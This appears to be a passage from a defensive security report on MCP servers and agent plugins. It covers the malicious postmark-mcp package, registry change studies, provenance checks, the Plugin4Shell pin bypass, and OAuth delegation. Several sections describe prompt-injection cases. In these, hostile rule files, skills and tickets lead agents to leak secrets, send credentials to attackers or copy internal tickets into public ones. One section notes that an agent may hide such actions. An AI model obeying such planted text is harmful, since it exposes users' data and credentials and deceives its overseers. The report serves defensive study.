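The best-known example is the npm package `postmark-mcp`, which let agents send email through Postmark, a mail delivery service. Koi, a security company that sells protection against such packages, reported in September 2025 that the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The agent received only confirmation that the email had been sent.

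Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the developer copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it on npm under the same name. A reviewer who approved version 1.0.15 after reading all of its code could have been right about the code, but checking who had published it might have raised doubts.

Koi estimated that the package exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day at about 300 organisations, but called these figures a guess. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. At 1,500 a week, the package would have reached that total early in its second week. The 15 clean versions therefore probably spanned days rather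 than the months of reliable service that Koi's account suggests.

ThaiCERT dates the hostile version to 17 September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* says Koi published its report on 25 September. Anyone who installed updates automatically could have had a week of email stolen by then. A company that compared version 1.0.16 with 1.0.15 before installing it would have had a good chance of catching the change, because the comparison would have shown a single new line containing a stranger's email address.

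### How often servers change

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the registry that had multiple versions. Of these, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, packages or remote addresses. Kraishan classes a change as silent if the names and identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes, and 40.6 per cent of the servers had at least one such change. The remote address had moved to a different host for 370 servers (4.2 per cent).

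Suppose the example company's 40 managed plugins each contain one server and are typical of the registry's multi-version servers. About 20 would then have changed since they first appeared in the registry, 16 of them silently, and about 2 would have moved to another host. If the 40 were instead typical of the whole registry, where most servers have only one version, about 8 would have changed, 7 of them silently, and about 1 would have moved. A company that chooses mature products from large suppliers might see fewer changes of host, but probably also more frequent releases.

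Most of these changes are harmless. Kraishan assumes that most of the 370 moves were ordinary changes of hosting provider, but neither the registry nor an agent that already has the server installed can tell them from a takeover. The silent changes were mostly rewritten descriptions, which Bharti notes are limited to 100 characters in this registry, and many of those edits may have been trivial.

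On the other hand, the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A server could replace every instruction it gives the model without changing its registry entry, and Kraishan's figures would not include the change. So 40.6 per cent is probably too high an estimate of important changes that users can't see, but it excludes changes to tool definitions, which matter most.

Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suspects that careless development causes both. But the comparison doesn't account for the amount of code, and larger projects may have more versions and more findings. An administrator could reasonably treat frequent silent changes as a reason to review a server sooner, but not as evidence that it is unsafe.

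Kraishan also reports that the median time to a server's first change was zero days and concludes that a typical review is out of date the same day. That conclusion is too strong, because the median includes only servers that changed and measures time from when the publisher first listed the server, not from when a user reviewed it. Publishers often correct a new listing within hours, but those early corrections are a poor guide to how soon a server will change after somebody approves it six months later.

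### When to review again

Bharti observed the same registry 120 times over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, and covered 19,099 servers. The entries never changed for about three quarters of the servers with enough observations, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for 61 per cent of all changes. Kraishan's 51.1 per cent is not directly comparable because it excludes servers with a single version. In that census, 21 per cent of all servers in the registry had changed.

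Because a few servers change so often, projecting from the daily rate overstates how many servers change in a month. On a typical day, 1.465 per cent of servers changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 35.8 per cent, would have changed after 30 days. Bharti measured only 11.9 per cent, because many of the changes were to servers that had already changed. In a catalogue of 40 servers, about 5 would have a changed entry after a month, not 14.

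Bharti tested whether reviewers should spend most of their time on the servers that have changed most in the past, and advises against relying on this approach. An auditor who rechecked the 5 per cent of servers with the most past description changes would have caught only about 20 per cent of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Past changes did help to predict future ones, but only 5 per cent of servers had any earlier description change. About half of the servers that later changed were also new arrivals with no history.

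Bharti instead recommends storing a hash of the reviewed text (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) and reviewing the server again as soon as the hash changes. A regular check of the entire catalogue should cover whatever this misses. For the whole registry, changed hashes would trigger about 39 reviews a day, and a monthly check of everything would add about 630 a day.

Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial scanner for MCP servers, and may profit if companies decide they need continual rechecking. Bharti released the data and code behind the main results, so others can repeat most of the study without trusting the author. The study also includes an embarrassing finding about the scanner. Of its 18,543 current verdicts, 747 were about descriptions that the registry no longer published, and in 379 of these cases the text was already out of date when the scanner judged it.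 Readers can't verify those counts because Bharti hasn't released the scanner's records.

The main limitation is that Bharti studied only registry entries. The results show how long descriptions stay the same, which, as Bharti repeatedly says, doesn't establish how long a server stays safe. None of the work discussed here measures how often live tool definitions change.

At two weeks of specialist time per server, a full review of all 40 would take 3,200 hours, nearly two years for one person, so the example company can't repeat it every month. But it can apply the same method to more useful material by storing hashes of each server's code, installed dependencies and tool definitions, and having the specialists read only the differences when a hash changes. Fogel recommends that the makers of MCP clients do this for tool definitions and ask for approval again after a change. That would have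 exposed the server that turned hostile after three calls, if the client had compared the definitions every time it received them.

It would not have exposed a remote version of `postmark-mcp`, because the operator could have added the blind copy on their own machine and left every tool definition unchanged. The company would have to look for the effects, for example by regularly sending test emails and checking the mail log for unexpected recipients, and it would miss any effect it did not think to look for.

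Comparing hashes also can't reveal that an unchanged server has become unsafe. The code of the archived reference servers that Zorz describes had not changed when Glow Labs reported flaws in them, so no hash would have prompted a new review. Only a regular check of the whole catalogue would have led someone to re-examine the old GitHub server.

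## What does a tool's provenance prove?

The example company could use a stored hash to confirm that its copy of the tracker server hasn't changed since the review. The hash wouldn't show who wrote the server, or whether the package on npm came from the code in the public repository. A catalogue could list a tool as "verified" based on any one of these facts, so administrators need to ask exactly what was verified.

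| Claim about the tracker server | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A particular party published it | Verified namespace | The party is hostile, or a thief controls its account |
| It comes from a particular repository | Repository link | The package contains code that isn't in the repository |
| A particular process built it from that source | Build attestation | The source itself contains the malicious code |
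| Its bytes haven't changed | Content hash or signature | The bytes were hostile from the start |
| It behaves well | None of the above | |

### Publisher and source

Suppose Dana, who wrote the tracker server, publishes from the GitHub account `dana-dev`. A catalogue can reserve all names that begin with `dana-dev` for whoever controls that account. This reserved prefix is called a namespace. A stranger can't publish under it without taking over the account. The account check doesn't show whether Dana is honest, and a thief with her stolen password would also pass it.

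A repository link is weaker evidence, because a publisher can often enter any address. GitHub's *cli plugin reference*, the documentation for plugins in Copilot's command-line tool, lists a plugin's author and repository as optional fields. The developer of the malicious `postmark-mcp` package had copied its code from Postmark's official repository and could have listed that repository as the source. Anyone who followed the link would have reviewed Postmark's code, which didn't contain the line that copied every email.

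### Build and contents

A build attestation connects the package to the source. If Dana uses one for version 2.4.1, it works like this:

1. A build service fetches one exact commit from her repository and builds the package.
2. The service calculates the package's hash.
3. It signs a statement that contains the repository, the commit, the build instructions and the hash.
4. The example company downloads the package, calculates the hash again, compares it with the one in the statement and checks the signature.

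If malware on Dana's laptop added a line to the package before she uploaded it, the hashes would differ. But if somebody sneaked the same line into the repository, the build service would include it and sign an accurate statement about a malicious package.

Benjamin Kapner's guide to securing Claude Code plugins, which Red Hat published in August 2026, distinguishes attestations from Trusted Publishing. With Trusted Publishing, a package index accepts releases from one repository and workflow, identified by a short-lived token. This proves who triggered a release, while an attestation also shows what built it. Kapner recommends SLSA, a framework for such evidence, and Sigstore, which signs packages with short-lived certificates and records each signature in a public log. Dana would have no permanent signing key for a thief to steal, and she could search the log for signatures she didn't make.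 npm and PyPI, Python's package index, already support Sigstore, so she wouldn't have to build any of this.

Hashes and signatures both reveal altered bytes, but a hash matches only one version, while a signature is valid for anything the key holder signs, including a hostile update or an old release with a known flaw. If the developer of `postmark-mcp` had signed every release, version 1.0.16 would have passed a signature check. A company checking against the stored hash of version 1.0.15 would have rejected it. The stored hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change, because someone who can replace both a file and the hash published beside it can make them match.

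### Good behaviour

A tool can have all of this evidence in order and still do harm. Kapner describes Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official Claude Code marketplace, which read rule files from a developer's project and passed their contents to the model through a trusted channel. Anyone who could plant a file in the project could influence the agent. Researchers at Pluto Security tested five hostile files disguised as ordinary project conventions on Claude Opus 4.6, and all five made the model leak secrets. The test was small and used only one model, but it is enough to show the problem. Hookify came from the expected place, and no one had tampered with it. Anthropic closed the report because the user had trusted the folder, the same position it took in the earlier dispute over Claude Code.

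Skills are even harder to judge from their provenance. Kapner gives a harmless and a harmful version of a skill that checks a project's configuration. The harmful one adds a few sentences that tell the agent to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to a web address. The skill's author could produce a valid signature for either version.

Kapner also suggests that maintainers test their own promises. If Dana claims that her server contacts only the tracker, an automated test should fail whenever the server contacts anything else. A signed record that the test passed would be some evidence of good behaviour, but only for the situations the test covers. An attacker who controls the repository can weaken the test in the same change that adds the malicious code.

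### What the official registry checks

The official MCP registry mainly verifies the publisher. It stores a description of each server and where to get it, while the code stays on npm, PyPI or the operator's own machines. The registry opened as a preview in September 2025. Under its publishing rules from that time, someone who signs in with GitHub can use only names that begin with `io.github.` and their account or organisation name. To use a name based on a web domain, a publisher must prove control of the domain by putting a public key in its DNS records or on its website, then signing the login with the matching private key.

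The registry also checks that a package belongs with its entry. An npm package, for example, must contain the server's registry name in its `package.json` file, and only someone who can publish the package can add that name. Dana therefore can't list another developer's package as hers. But the check doesn't connect the package to any source code, and in August 2026 Kraishan still found many entries with no usable repository.

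The registry leaves the search for malware and vulnerabilities to the package indexes and to the catalogues that reuse its entries.

The namespace check would have helped somewhat against `postmark-mcp`. Its developer could have registered it under a personal account or domain, but not under Postmark's domain, and a careful user might have noticed. The check helps less against someone who registers a domain that resembles Postmark's, because that person does control the domain, so users still have to know the correct name. Someone who buys an expired domain could also pass the check, because they now control it.

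### What a commit pin promises

A plugin catalogue can fix an entry to one commit, an exact snapshot of a repository. Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash calculated from its files and history, so any change to the files produces a different hash. In Copilot's format, an entry for the tracker plugin could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "tracker",
  "source": {
    "source": "github",
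    "repo": "dana-dev/tracker-plugin",
    "sha": "3f1c9a7e5b2d8046c1e9f7a35d60b8427ce91fa4"
  }
}
```

The `sha` field pins the entry to a specific commit. The entry could instead name a branch or a tag such as `v2.4.1`, but people with sufficient rights to the repository can move either one to other code.

In 2025, attackers stole a maintainer's token and moved the `v1` tag of a small build component, `reviewdog/action-setup`, to malicious code, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025). Another component, `tj-actions/changed-files`, used that tag and leaked a token of its own. The attackers used this second token to move a tag that a Coinbase project relied on. After a Coinbase maintainer noticed and deleted the affected workflow, the attackers pointed every tag of `tj-actions/changed-files` to malicious code. Projects that used these tags received different code without changing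 their own configuration. A project that had specified the full hash of a clean commit would have kept getting the clean code.

GitHub's documentation recommends using a commit hash for installs that are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves". In September 2026, the security company AIR reported that four coding agents had not provided this protection.

### The check that four agents omitted

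AIR researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman named the flaw Plugin4Shell. It affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) explains that the agents asked git for the pinned commit but never checked what they received. Git allows a branch name to look like a commit hash, and when a name could refer to either a branch or a commit, git may choose the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this ambiguity to deliver other code, and the agent would still report a successful install at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a different ambiguity in its download procedure, with the same result.

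The attacker has to control the repository, either as its dishonest author or by stealing a maintainer's account. AIR had already shown with its hijacked skills that takeovers can happen on a large scale. The attack can work even if the marketplace is honest and its reviewers were right about the commit they examined.

The fix takes one line, according to Constantin. After the download, the agent uses git to check which commit is in the plugin's folder and stops if it differs from the pinned commit. This check has to happen before the agent runs a hook or starts a server from that folder.

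Automatic updates made the flaw much more serious. When a marketplace approved a new version and changed the pin, Claude Code and Codex repeated the faulty download in the background. A correctly reviewed update could therefore deliver unreviewed code to every existing user, which at the example company could have meant 2,000 laptops.

Copilot users were less exposed to this part of the attack. According to GitHub's documentation, only plugins from Copilot's built-in marketplace update automatically by default. Users or administrators can turn on automatic updates for other marketplaces, but a setting in a project's repository can't. A Copilot user who installed or updated an affected plugin by hand could still receive the wrong code.

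### GitHub's objection

The version of the attack that affects Claude Code, Codex and Copilot works only if the hosting service accepts branch names that look like hashes. Help Net Security reports that GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow them. The relevant host is the one that holds the plugin's own repository, so if the example company keeps its marketplace on GitHub but lists a plugin that Dana keeps on Bitbucket, GitHub's rule doesn't prevent the attack.

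GitHub raised its rule as an objection, according to the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it. AIR replied that Copilot also installs plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's documentation supports AIR, since it lists any git address as a possible source and recommends pins without saying that they protect only plugins hosted on GitHub. GitHub is right about plugins on its own service, but its promise to Copilot's users is not limited to those plugins.

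AIR also exaggerated when it told Help Net Security that anyone who installs marketplace plugins with one of these agents is exposed. Its own findings exclude plugins hosted on GitHub for three of the four agents. Gemini CLI is the exception because its variant of the attack doesn't need a name that looks like a hash, so GitHub's rule may not stop it. AIR built working exploits for all four agents, but Help Net Security mentions no attacks by criminals. Nobody has published a count of pinned plugins hosted outside GitHub, so readers can't assess the claim of "millions of agents affected" in the title of AIR's *Plugin4Shell*.

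### How the four companies responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told the companies in June and published its report on 17 September. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fixed version | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR but left it out of the release notes |
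| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub pointed to its ban on branch names that look like hashes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it had deprecated the product |

Digital Matters published this comparison on 6 October and still listed no fix for Copilot. A company whose developers use Copilot can reduce the risk by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, or by copying the plugins it needs into a repository it controls.

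Anthropic fixed the flaw within weeks but did not announce the fix. The nine release notes for version 2.1.179 cover matters such as scrolling and dropped connections, so they gave administrators no reason to update quickly. Anthropic arguably had reason to say nothing over the summer, when an announcement could have shown attackers how to target Codex users before OpenAI had a fix. That reason no longer applied once AIR had published. Yet by 18 September, according to The Hacker News as cited by Digital Matters, none of the four companies had issued an advisory and the flaw had no CVE number.

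Google advises users of Gemini CLI to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which Help Net Security describes as built without this kind of pinning. An agent without pinning isn't vulnerable to pin bypasses, but its users need some other assurance that they are running the code somebody reviewed.

AIR says customers of its own marketplace and filter were unaffected, although it also argues that no marketplace can fix the flaw. Both statements could be true if AIR's products change where the code comes from or inspect it on the laptop, but the claim about its customers also promotes those products.

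### Why Red Hat found no pins

AIR found a way around Claude Code's pins, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in June. This contradicts Kapner's claim, made a month before AIR published its report, that updates to Claude Code plugins had "no version pinning, no content hash".

Kapner is most likely describing what happens when nobody sets a pin. He warns that a user who reruns an install gets whatever is on the default branch then. That fits a catalogue entry without a commit hash, which is optional in Copilot's format. But Kapner also says the marketplace offers no pinning by content hash, which is too strong for Claude Code. A commit hash is a kind of content hash, and Claude Code has verified it since version 2.1.179, if Anthropic's confirmation to AIR is accurate.

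A marketplace may not pin its plugins, so administrators should check each catalogue entry. Kapner recommends that maintainers publish releases under tags and use GitHub's settings to prevent anyone from moving them. This is better than following the default branch, but unlike a commit pin that the agent verifies, it relies on the maintainer to keep those settings in place.

Even a working pin covers only the files in the plugin's repository. The tracker server and its dependencies come from npm and need their own pins.

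### Signed tool definitions

Tool definitions need separate protection because a server can send new ones while it runs. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed a solution in 2025, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). For the tracker server, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Dana gives each tool definition a version number and signs it, together with the permissions the tool requires.
2. The host receives the definition and checks the signature with Dana's public key.
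3. The developer approves the tool, and the host stores what they approved.
4. In later sessions, the host compares the new definition with the stored one. If Dana has released a new version or requires more permissions, the host asks for approval again. If the text has changed without a valid signature, the host rejects it.

The proposal can also use OAuth, so that an identity provider vouches for the tool's publisher and permissions. Unlike a name check, signature verification would reject an imitation of the `add_comment` tool made without Dana's key, even if its name and description were identical to the original's. The text-formatting server that changed its instructions after three calls couldn't have put new text into its definitions under the old approval, provided the host verified the definitions each time they arrived. Verification doesn't cover instructions in a tool's results,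 because nobody signs those results in advance.

ETDI depends on the host having the right public key for Dana, on nobody having stolen her private key, and on users reading what has changed. If the tracker server gets a new version every week, developers will probably start approving updates without reading them. At the example company, the specialists could approve each new definition once for everyone, which would make ETDI more useful there than for a developer working alone.

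The July 2026 revision of the protocol doesn't require any of this, but a host could adopt parts of ETDI on its own. It could compare each definition with the approved one without publishers' cooperation, though signatures are useful only if publishers provide them.

### Attested admission

MCP proposal 2809, from May 2026, concerns attested admission, in which a host must verify signed evidence about a tool server before working with it. This suits local servers, because a malicious one can steal files as soon as it starts, before the host checks its tool definitions.

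The example company could use the general method to enforce its own reviews. After the specialists approve version 2.4.1, the company signs a statement that contains the hash of the server and its dependencies. Before starting the server on a laptop, the host calculates the hash of the installed files, looks for a statement with that hash and verifies the company's signature. It starts the server only if it finds a matching statement with a valid signature. Unlike the allowlist of start commands, this check would detect that `npx` had fetched different code.

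The host must make the check correctly, and Plugin4Shell showed that four large vendors had failed to make a simpler one. The company must also keep its signing key safe and be able to withdraw a statement when someone finds a flaw in an approved server. Otherwise, the host would keep admitting the flawed version because its statement would still be valid. The signature's value also depends on the quality of the review behind it.

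The July 2026 revision, published two months after the proposal, still allows a host to start a server without any attestation. A company that wants such a check has to build it outside the host, for example by packaging approved servers itself and blocking other programs on its laptops.

### Why a signed description doesn't identify remote code

Both methods are harder to apply to a remote server, because the host can't hash a program on someone else's machine and can verify only what the operator sends.

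Suppose Dana runs the tracker server as a remote service and signs its definition of `add_comment`. The signature depends on two inputs:

signature = Sign(Dana's private key, hash of the definition)

The program that adds the comments isn't one of them. On Monday the service runs the code the company's specialists reviewed. On Tuesday Dana, or someone who has broken into her server, replaces it with a version that also sends every comment to another address. The service still returns the same definition with the same signature, so the developer's host checks the signature and finds it valid, as it did on Monday.

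Neither the encrypted connection nor a commit pin in the plugin would reveal a change on the server. The connection's certificate shows only that the host has reached the right domain, and the pinned file contains the server's address, which hasn't changed.

A build attestation comes closer, but it doesn't prove which package is running. Dana can publish an attestation proving that one package came from the reviewed source, and then run a different package.

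Some processors can close much of this gap through remote attestation. The chip measures the program that the server loads and signs the result together with a random number from the client, so the operator can't replay an old answer. The client compares the measurement with the one it expects for the reviewed build. The company has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Dana has to run her service on hardware that supports attestation. The measurement may not cover data or settings that the program loads later, or the tracker's own systems behind it.

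For most companies, running the reviewed package on their own machine would be simpler. The example company would then know which version of the tracker server handles its developers' requests, though it would have to install security updates itself.

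## Whose identity and permissions does an agent's tool call carry?

If the example company runs the tracker server on its own machine, it knows which code handles its developers' requests. But the tracker behind that server receives only a credential with each request, and one credential rarely identifies all four parties that contribute to a comment.

| Party | In the example | What can identify it to the tracker |
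|---|---|---|
| User | Maria, a developer | Her account, or a token she approved |
| Agent | The coding agent on her laptop | A credential of its own |
| MCP server | The tracker server | The server's own credential for the tracker |
| Publisher | Dana, who wrote the server | Nothing in the call, only the package's provenance |

Suppose the company gives every copy of the tracker server the same API key. When Maria's agent adds a comment, the tracker writes a line like this in its audit log:

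```
2026-10-12 14:03:07  user=tracker-bot  action=comment.create  issue=4182
```

The entry proves only that somebody used the key. Maria may have asked for the comment, or her agent may have followed an instruction hidden in a ticket. A hostile update to Dana's server, or a thief who copied the key from any of 2,000 laptops, could have produced the same entry.

An investigator would have to look for other records. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's actions and the customer holds the logs of its own systems. He advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim, not as evidence. Mitiga sells incident response, but the advice is sound, because an agent that obeyed a hidden instruction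 may also have obeyed an instruction to conceal what it did.

If the agent used Maria's own password, the log would record its actions under her name. The company then could not tell her actions from the agent's, which matters if somebody later asks whether she approved a change.

### Hardy's compiler

A program can also misuse a credential that nobody has stolen. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Its customers used a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler also collected statistics in a file there, so the operators had given it the right to write to any file in SYSX. Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* calls this right a "home files license".

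Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the system's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to touch that file, but UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* explains that the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which allowed the write.

The compiler is the deputy in the title. It had authority from both the operators and the customer, and no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular file. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which combine the name of a resource with the right to use it. Under such a system, the customer would have given the compiler the right to write to a specific file instead of just its name. The customer had no right to write to the billing file, so they could not have given that right to the compiler.

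An outsider who files a ticket at the example company is in the customer's position. They can't read internal tickets, but the tracker server can. If the outsider persuades Maria's agent to search those tickets and copy the results into a public one, the tracker checks the server's credential and permits both actions. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) argues that agents will multiply such deputies and recommends capabilities for them too. Agents are arguably easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler because they may take direction from any text they read, while the compiler accepted a file name in only one place.

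### How MCP authorises a call

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a chapter of the July revision, defines a flow only for servers reached over HTTP. A local stdio server should take its credentials from its environment, usually from variables that the host sets when it starts the server. The sample policy in the section on central settings permits only a local tracker server, so the flow described below would not apply to that server.

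Suppose the company runs the tracker server as a remote service instead. The first time Maria's agent connects, the flow goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and replies with the address of a document about itself.
2. That document tells the client which authorisation server issues tokens for this MCP server. The client then fetches the authorisation server's details.
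3. The client obtains an ID. The preferred method is now a web address where the client's maker publishes its name and other details.
4. The client opens a login page in Maria's browser and names the tracker server as the one it wants a token for.
5. Maria signs in and approves the permissions. Her browser passes a one-time code back to the client.
6. The client verifies the code's origin if the authorisation server has included its name. It exchanges the code for an access token, together with a secret that it created before step 4. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without that secret.
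7. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and was issued for it.

Decoded, the token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example-co.com",
  "sub": "maria",
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/client.json",
  "aud": "https://tracker-mcp.example-co.com",
  "scope": "issues:read comments:write",
  "exp": 1791817200
}
```

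The `aud` (audience) field identifies the one server that may accept the token. The `scope` field lists what Maria approved, and `exp` is when the token expires, here about an hour after she signed in.

The client ID is only limited evidence of which agent is making the call. A coding agent on a laptop typically receives the one-time code at a `localhost` address, which refers to the laptop itself. Any other program on Maria's laptop can use such an address too, so it could impersonate the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that published client details can't prevent this by themselves, and recommends an extra warning to the user. Even a genuine ID identifies only the software, not the session or task.

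Permissions can grow over time. If Maria first approves only reading and later asks the agent to post a comment, the server should refuse and identify the missing permission, and the client should ask her to approve it. The client's new request also includes the permissions it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. But an approval for one unusual task, such as deleting an old project, may then stay in her later tokens long after she has forgotten it.

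To access the tracker, the tracker server must use a separate token, issued by the tracker's own authorisation server. The specification doesn't settle whose authority this second token carries. If the server stores one for each developer, the tracker can apply Maria's permissions and log her name. If it uses a single service account for everyone, the tracker's log would contain only `tracker-bot`, even though the connection between agent and server identifies Maria.

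### Why the server can't pass the token on

The specification forbids token passthrough, in which the tracker server accepts a token that Maria obtained for the tracker and forwards it with each request, although this would be simpler. Kraishan's scan of the public registry suggests that the practice is rare, though its figure of about half a per cent of servers is a minimum.

Forwarding works only if the tracker server stops checking the token's audience, because the token names the tracker, not the server, as its audience. If the company's chat service also skips this check for these tokens, a thief who breaks into the chat service can collect the tokens developers send there and use them on the tracker. If each service required tokens with its own audience, a stolen token would work on only one service.

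The logs also become unreliable. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the MCP server may be unable to read a token issued for another service, so it can't tell its callers apart. The tracker may record a request as coming from Maria's coding agent when the MCP server sent it. If the tracker allows trusted clients more requests per minute, the MCP server gets the higher limit too. Someone with a stolen token could also send it through the MCP server, whose network address the tracker trusts.

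The ban on forwarding tokens ensures that each token works for only one service and that each log records which party actually made the call. But if Dana's server is dishonest, it can misuse a proper second token for the tracker as easily as a forwarded one.

### A confused deputy during sign-in

OAuth can also create a confused deputy when an MCP server signs in to another company's service on behalf of many clients. Suppose the tracker belongs to an outside supplier that identifies the company's MCP server by one fixed client ID. The MCP server lets any new client register automatically. Maria has approved the server once, and the supplier has stored a cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask her again.

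1. An attacker registers their own client with the MCP server and gives an address they control as the place to send codes.
2. They send Maria a link that starts a sign-in for that client.
3. Maria clicks. The supplier finds the cookie, recognises the familiar client ID and skips the consent page.
4. The MCP server sends its one-time code to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the tracker through the MCP server as Maria.

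The supplier did nothing wrong, since Maria had approved that client ID and the supplier couldn't see that a different program was now using it. The maintainers therefore require such a server to ask the user for consent itself, separately for each client, before it contacts the supplier. The consent page must name the client, list the permissions and show where the token will go. Maria could still approve a stranger's client by mistake, but the page would give her a chance to notice.

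### Three ways to connect the company

The example company can give its agents access to the tracker through a shared key, a token that each developer delegates, or an identity that belongs to the agent and acts for a developer. The table is for a tracker that supports all three and applies the permissions of whoever the credential names.

| | Shared static key | Token delegated by each user | Agent identity acting for a user |
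|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the tracker's log | `tracker-bot` | Maria, and perhaps the client software | Maria and her agent |
| What the company can revoke | The key, for all 2,000 developers at once | Maria's grant to this client | The agent, Maria's grant to it, or both |
| What a stolen credential opens | Everything the key can reach, until somebody replaces it | What Maria delegated, until the token expires or somebody revokes it | Only what both Maria and the agent may do, until the token expires or somebody revokes it |

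The shared key is easy to set up and works with almost any service. Its main weakness is that if the company suspects that one laptop has been compromised, it has to cut off everybody or leave the thief's access in place. The key also prevents the MCP server from telling callers apart. Since the July revision removed sessions from the protocol, a server that needs to remember something between requests gives the client an identifier, such as a draft's number, and the client returns it with the next call. The server should check that the identifier belongs to the caller. It can't do this if all callers share one key, so anyone who guesses the number can open another developer's draft.

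A delegated token fixes most of this if the company also protects the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client uses to get new access tokens without asking Maria again. A stolen refresh token can give a thief access for much longer than the hour that a stolen access token might allow, so the specification requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't keep a secret, such as programs on a laptop.

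The separate agent identity adds a second limit. The company might let Maria delete projects but let her coding agent only read and comment on tickets. If a token names both Maria and the agent, the tracker can require that both have permission for an action. OAuth's token exchange standard has a field, `act`, that names the party acting for the user. The company could also suspend every copy of a faulty agent without locking anyone out of the tracker's website.

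This arrangement is the hardest to build. The tracker has to read the extra field and enforce both sets of permissions, and somebody has to create and retire identities for agents. It also adds no protection if Maria's agent keeps its credential in a file beside hers, where the same malware can read both. For the example company, delegated tokens are probably the best first step, with separate identities for agents that run unattended, because nobody is there to notice if those agents behave oddly.

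### What servers used in 2025

A year ago, most MCP servers fell well short of both of the better arrangements. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports a study by Astrix, which sells credential management for software and agents. The researchers collected README files from 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to classify the credentials they mentioned.

| Credentials mentioned | Share of servers |
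|---|---|
| Static API keys or access tokens | About 53% |
| OAuth | About 8.5% |
| Some credential of an unclear type | 26.4% |
| Any credential | About 88% |

Astrix describes the sample as over 5,200 servers, but about 30 per cent of the repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. The researchers also favoured projects with many stars and read only documentation, so the figures reflect what authors told users to do, not what companies run.

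If every server in the "unclear" group used OAuth, the OAuth share would rise to about 35 per cent, still well below the share with static credentials. If the group resembled the rest, static credentials would account for about 86 per cent of servers that need credentials. Static credentials are therefore more common than OAuth unless the language model often mistook one type for the other. Skverer doubts some of its yes-or-no answers on whether a server needs credentials, and the article reports no manual check of the model's accuracy.

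Among servers that used API keys, 79 per cent read them from environment variables. Half a year earlier, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) had described how long-lived keys reach servers through insecure configuration files. It attributed part of the problem to the services behind the servers, not all of which support OAuth. Astrix released a free tool that keeps the key out of configuration files by fetching it from a vault when the server starts. The tool then places the key in the server's environment, where a hostile server can still read it. Skverer acknowledges that the key still grants as much access and lasts as long as before.

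These figures are a baseline from October 2025, before the current revision of the protocol. The newer *Exposed by Design* found a similarly low rate of OAuth sign-in, but it tested how clients sign in to a server, while Astrix mostly examined how a server signs in to the service behind it. The newer rate therefore doesn't confirm Astrix's figures or show whether anything has improved.

### The Azure MCP Server flaw

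Removing static keys doesn't by itself prevent a confused deputy. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, can give a program a managed identity, an account whose tokens Azure issues automatically, so nobody has to store a key. Microsoft publishes an MCP server that lets agents manage Azure resources, and it can run under such an identity.

On 10 March 2026 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-26118, a flaw in this server. According to Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), an attacker who can interact with the agent can supply their own web address to a tool that expects an Azure resource identifier. The server then sends a request to that address and may attach its managed identity token, which the attacker can record and use.

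This is the same problem as Hardy's billing file, with a web address in place of a file name. The attacker needs no administrator rights and gains all the permissions of the server's identity, but no wider control of the customer's Azure account. Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10, credited one of its own employees with the discovery and fixed it in versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17. It knew of no attacks when it published the advisory.

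Checking the token's audience would not have helped much, since the attacker can use the stolen token at the service it was issued for. The server has to refuse to send a token to an address outside Azure. If the server had used each caller's own delegated token, a dishonest caller would have captured only a token for permissions they already had, but an attacker who planted the address in a document that Maria's agent read would have captured Maria's token.

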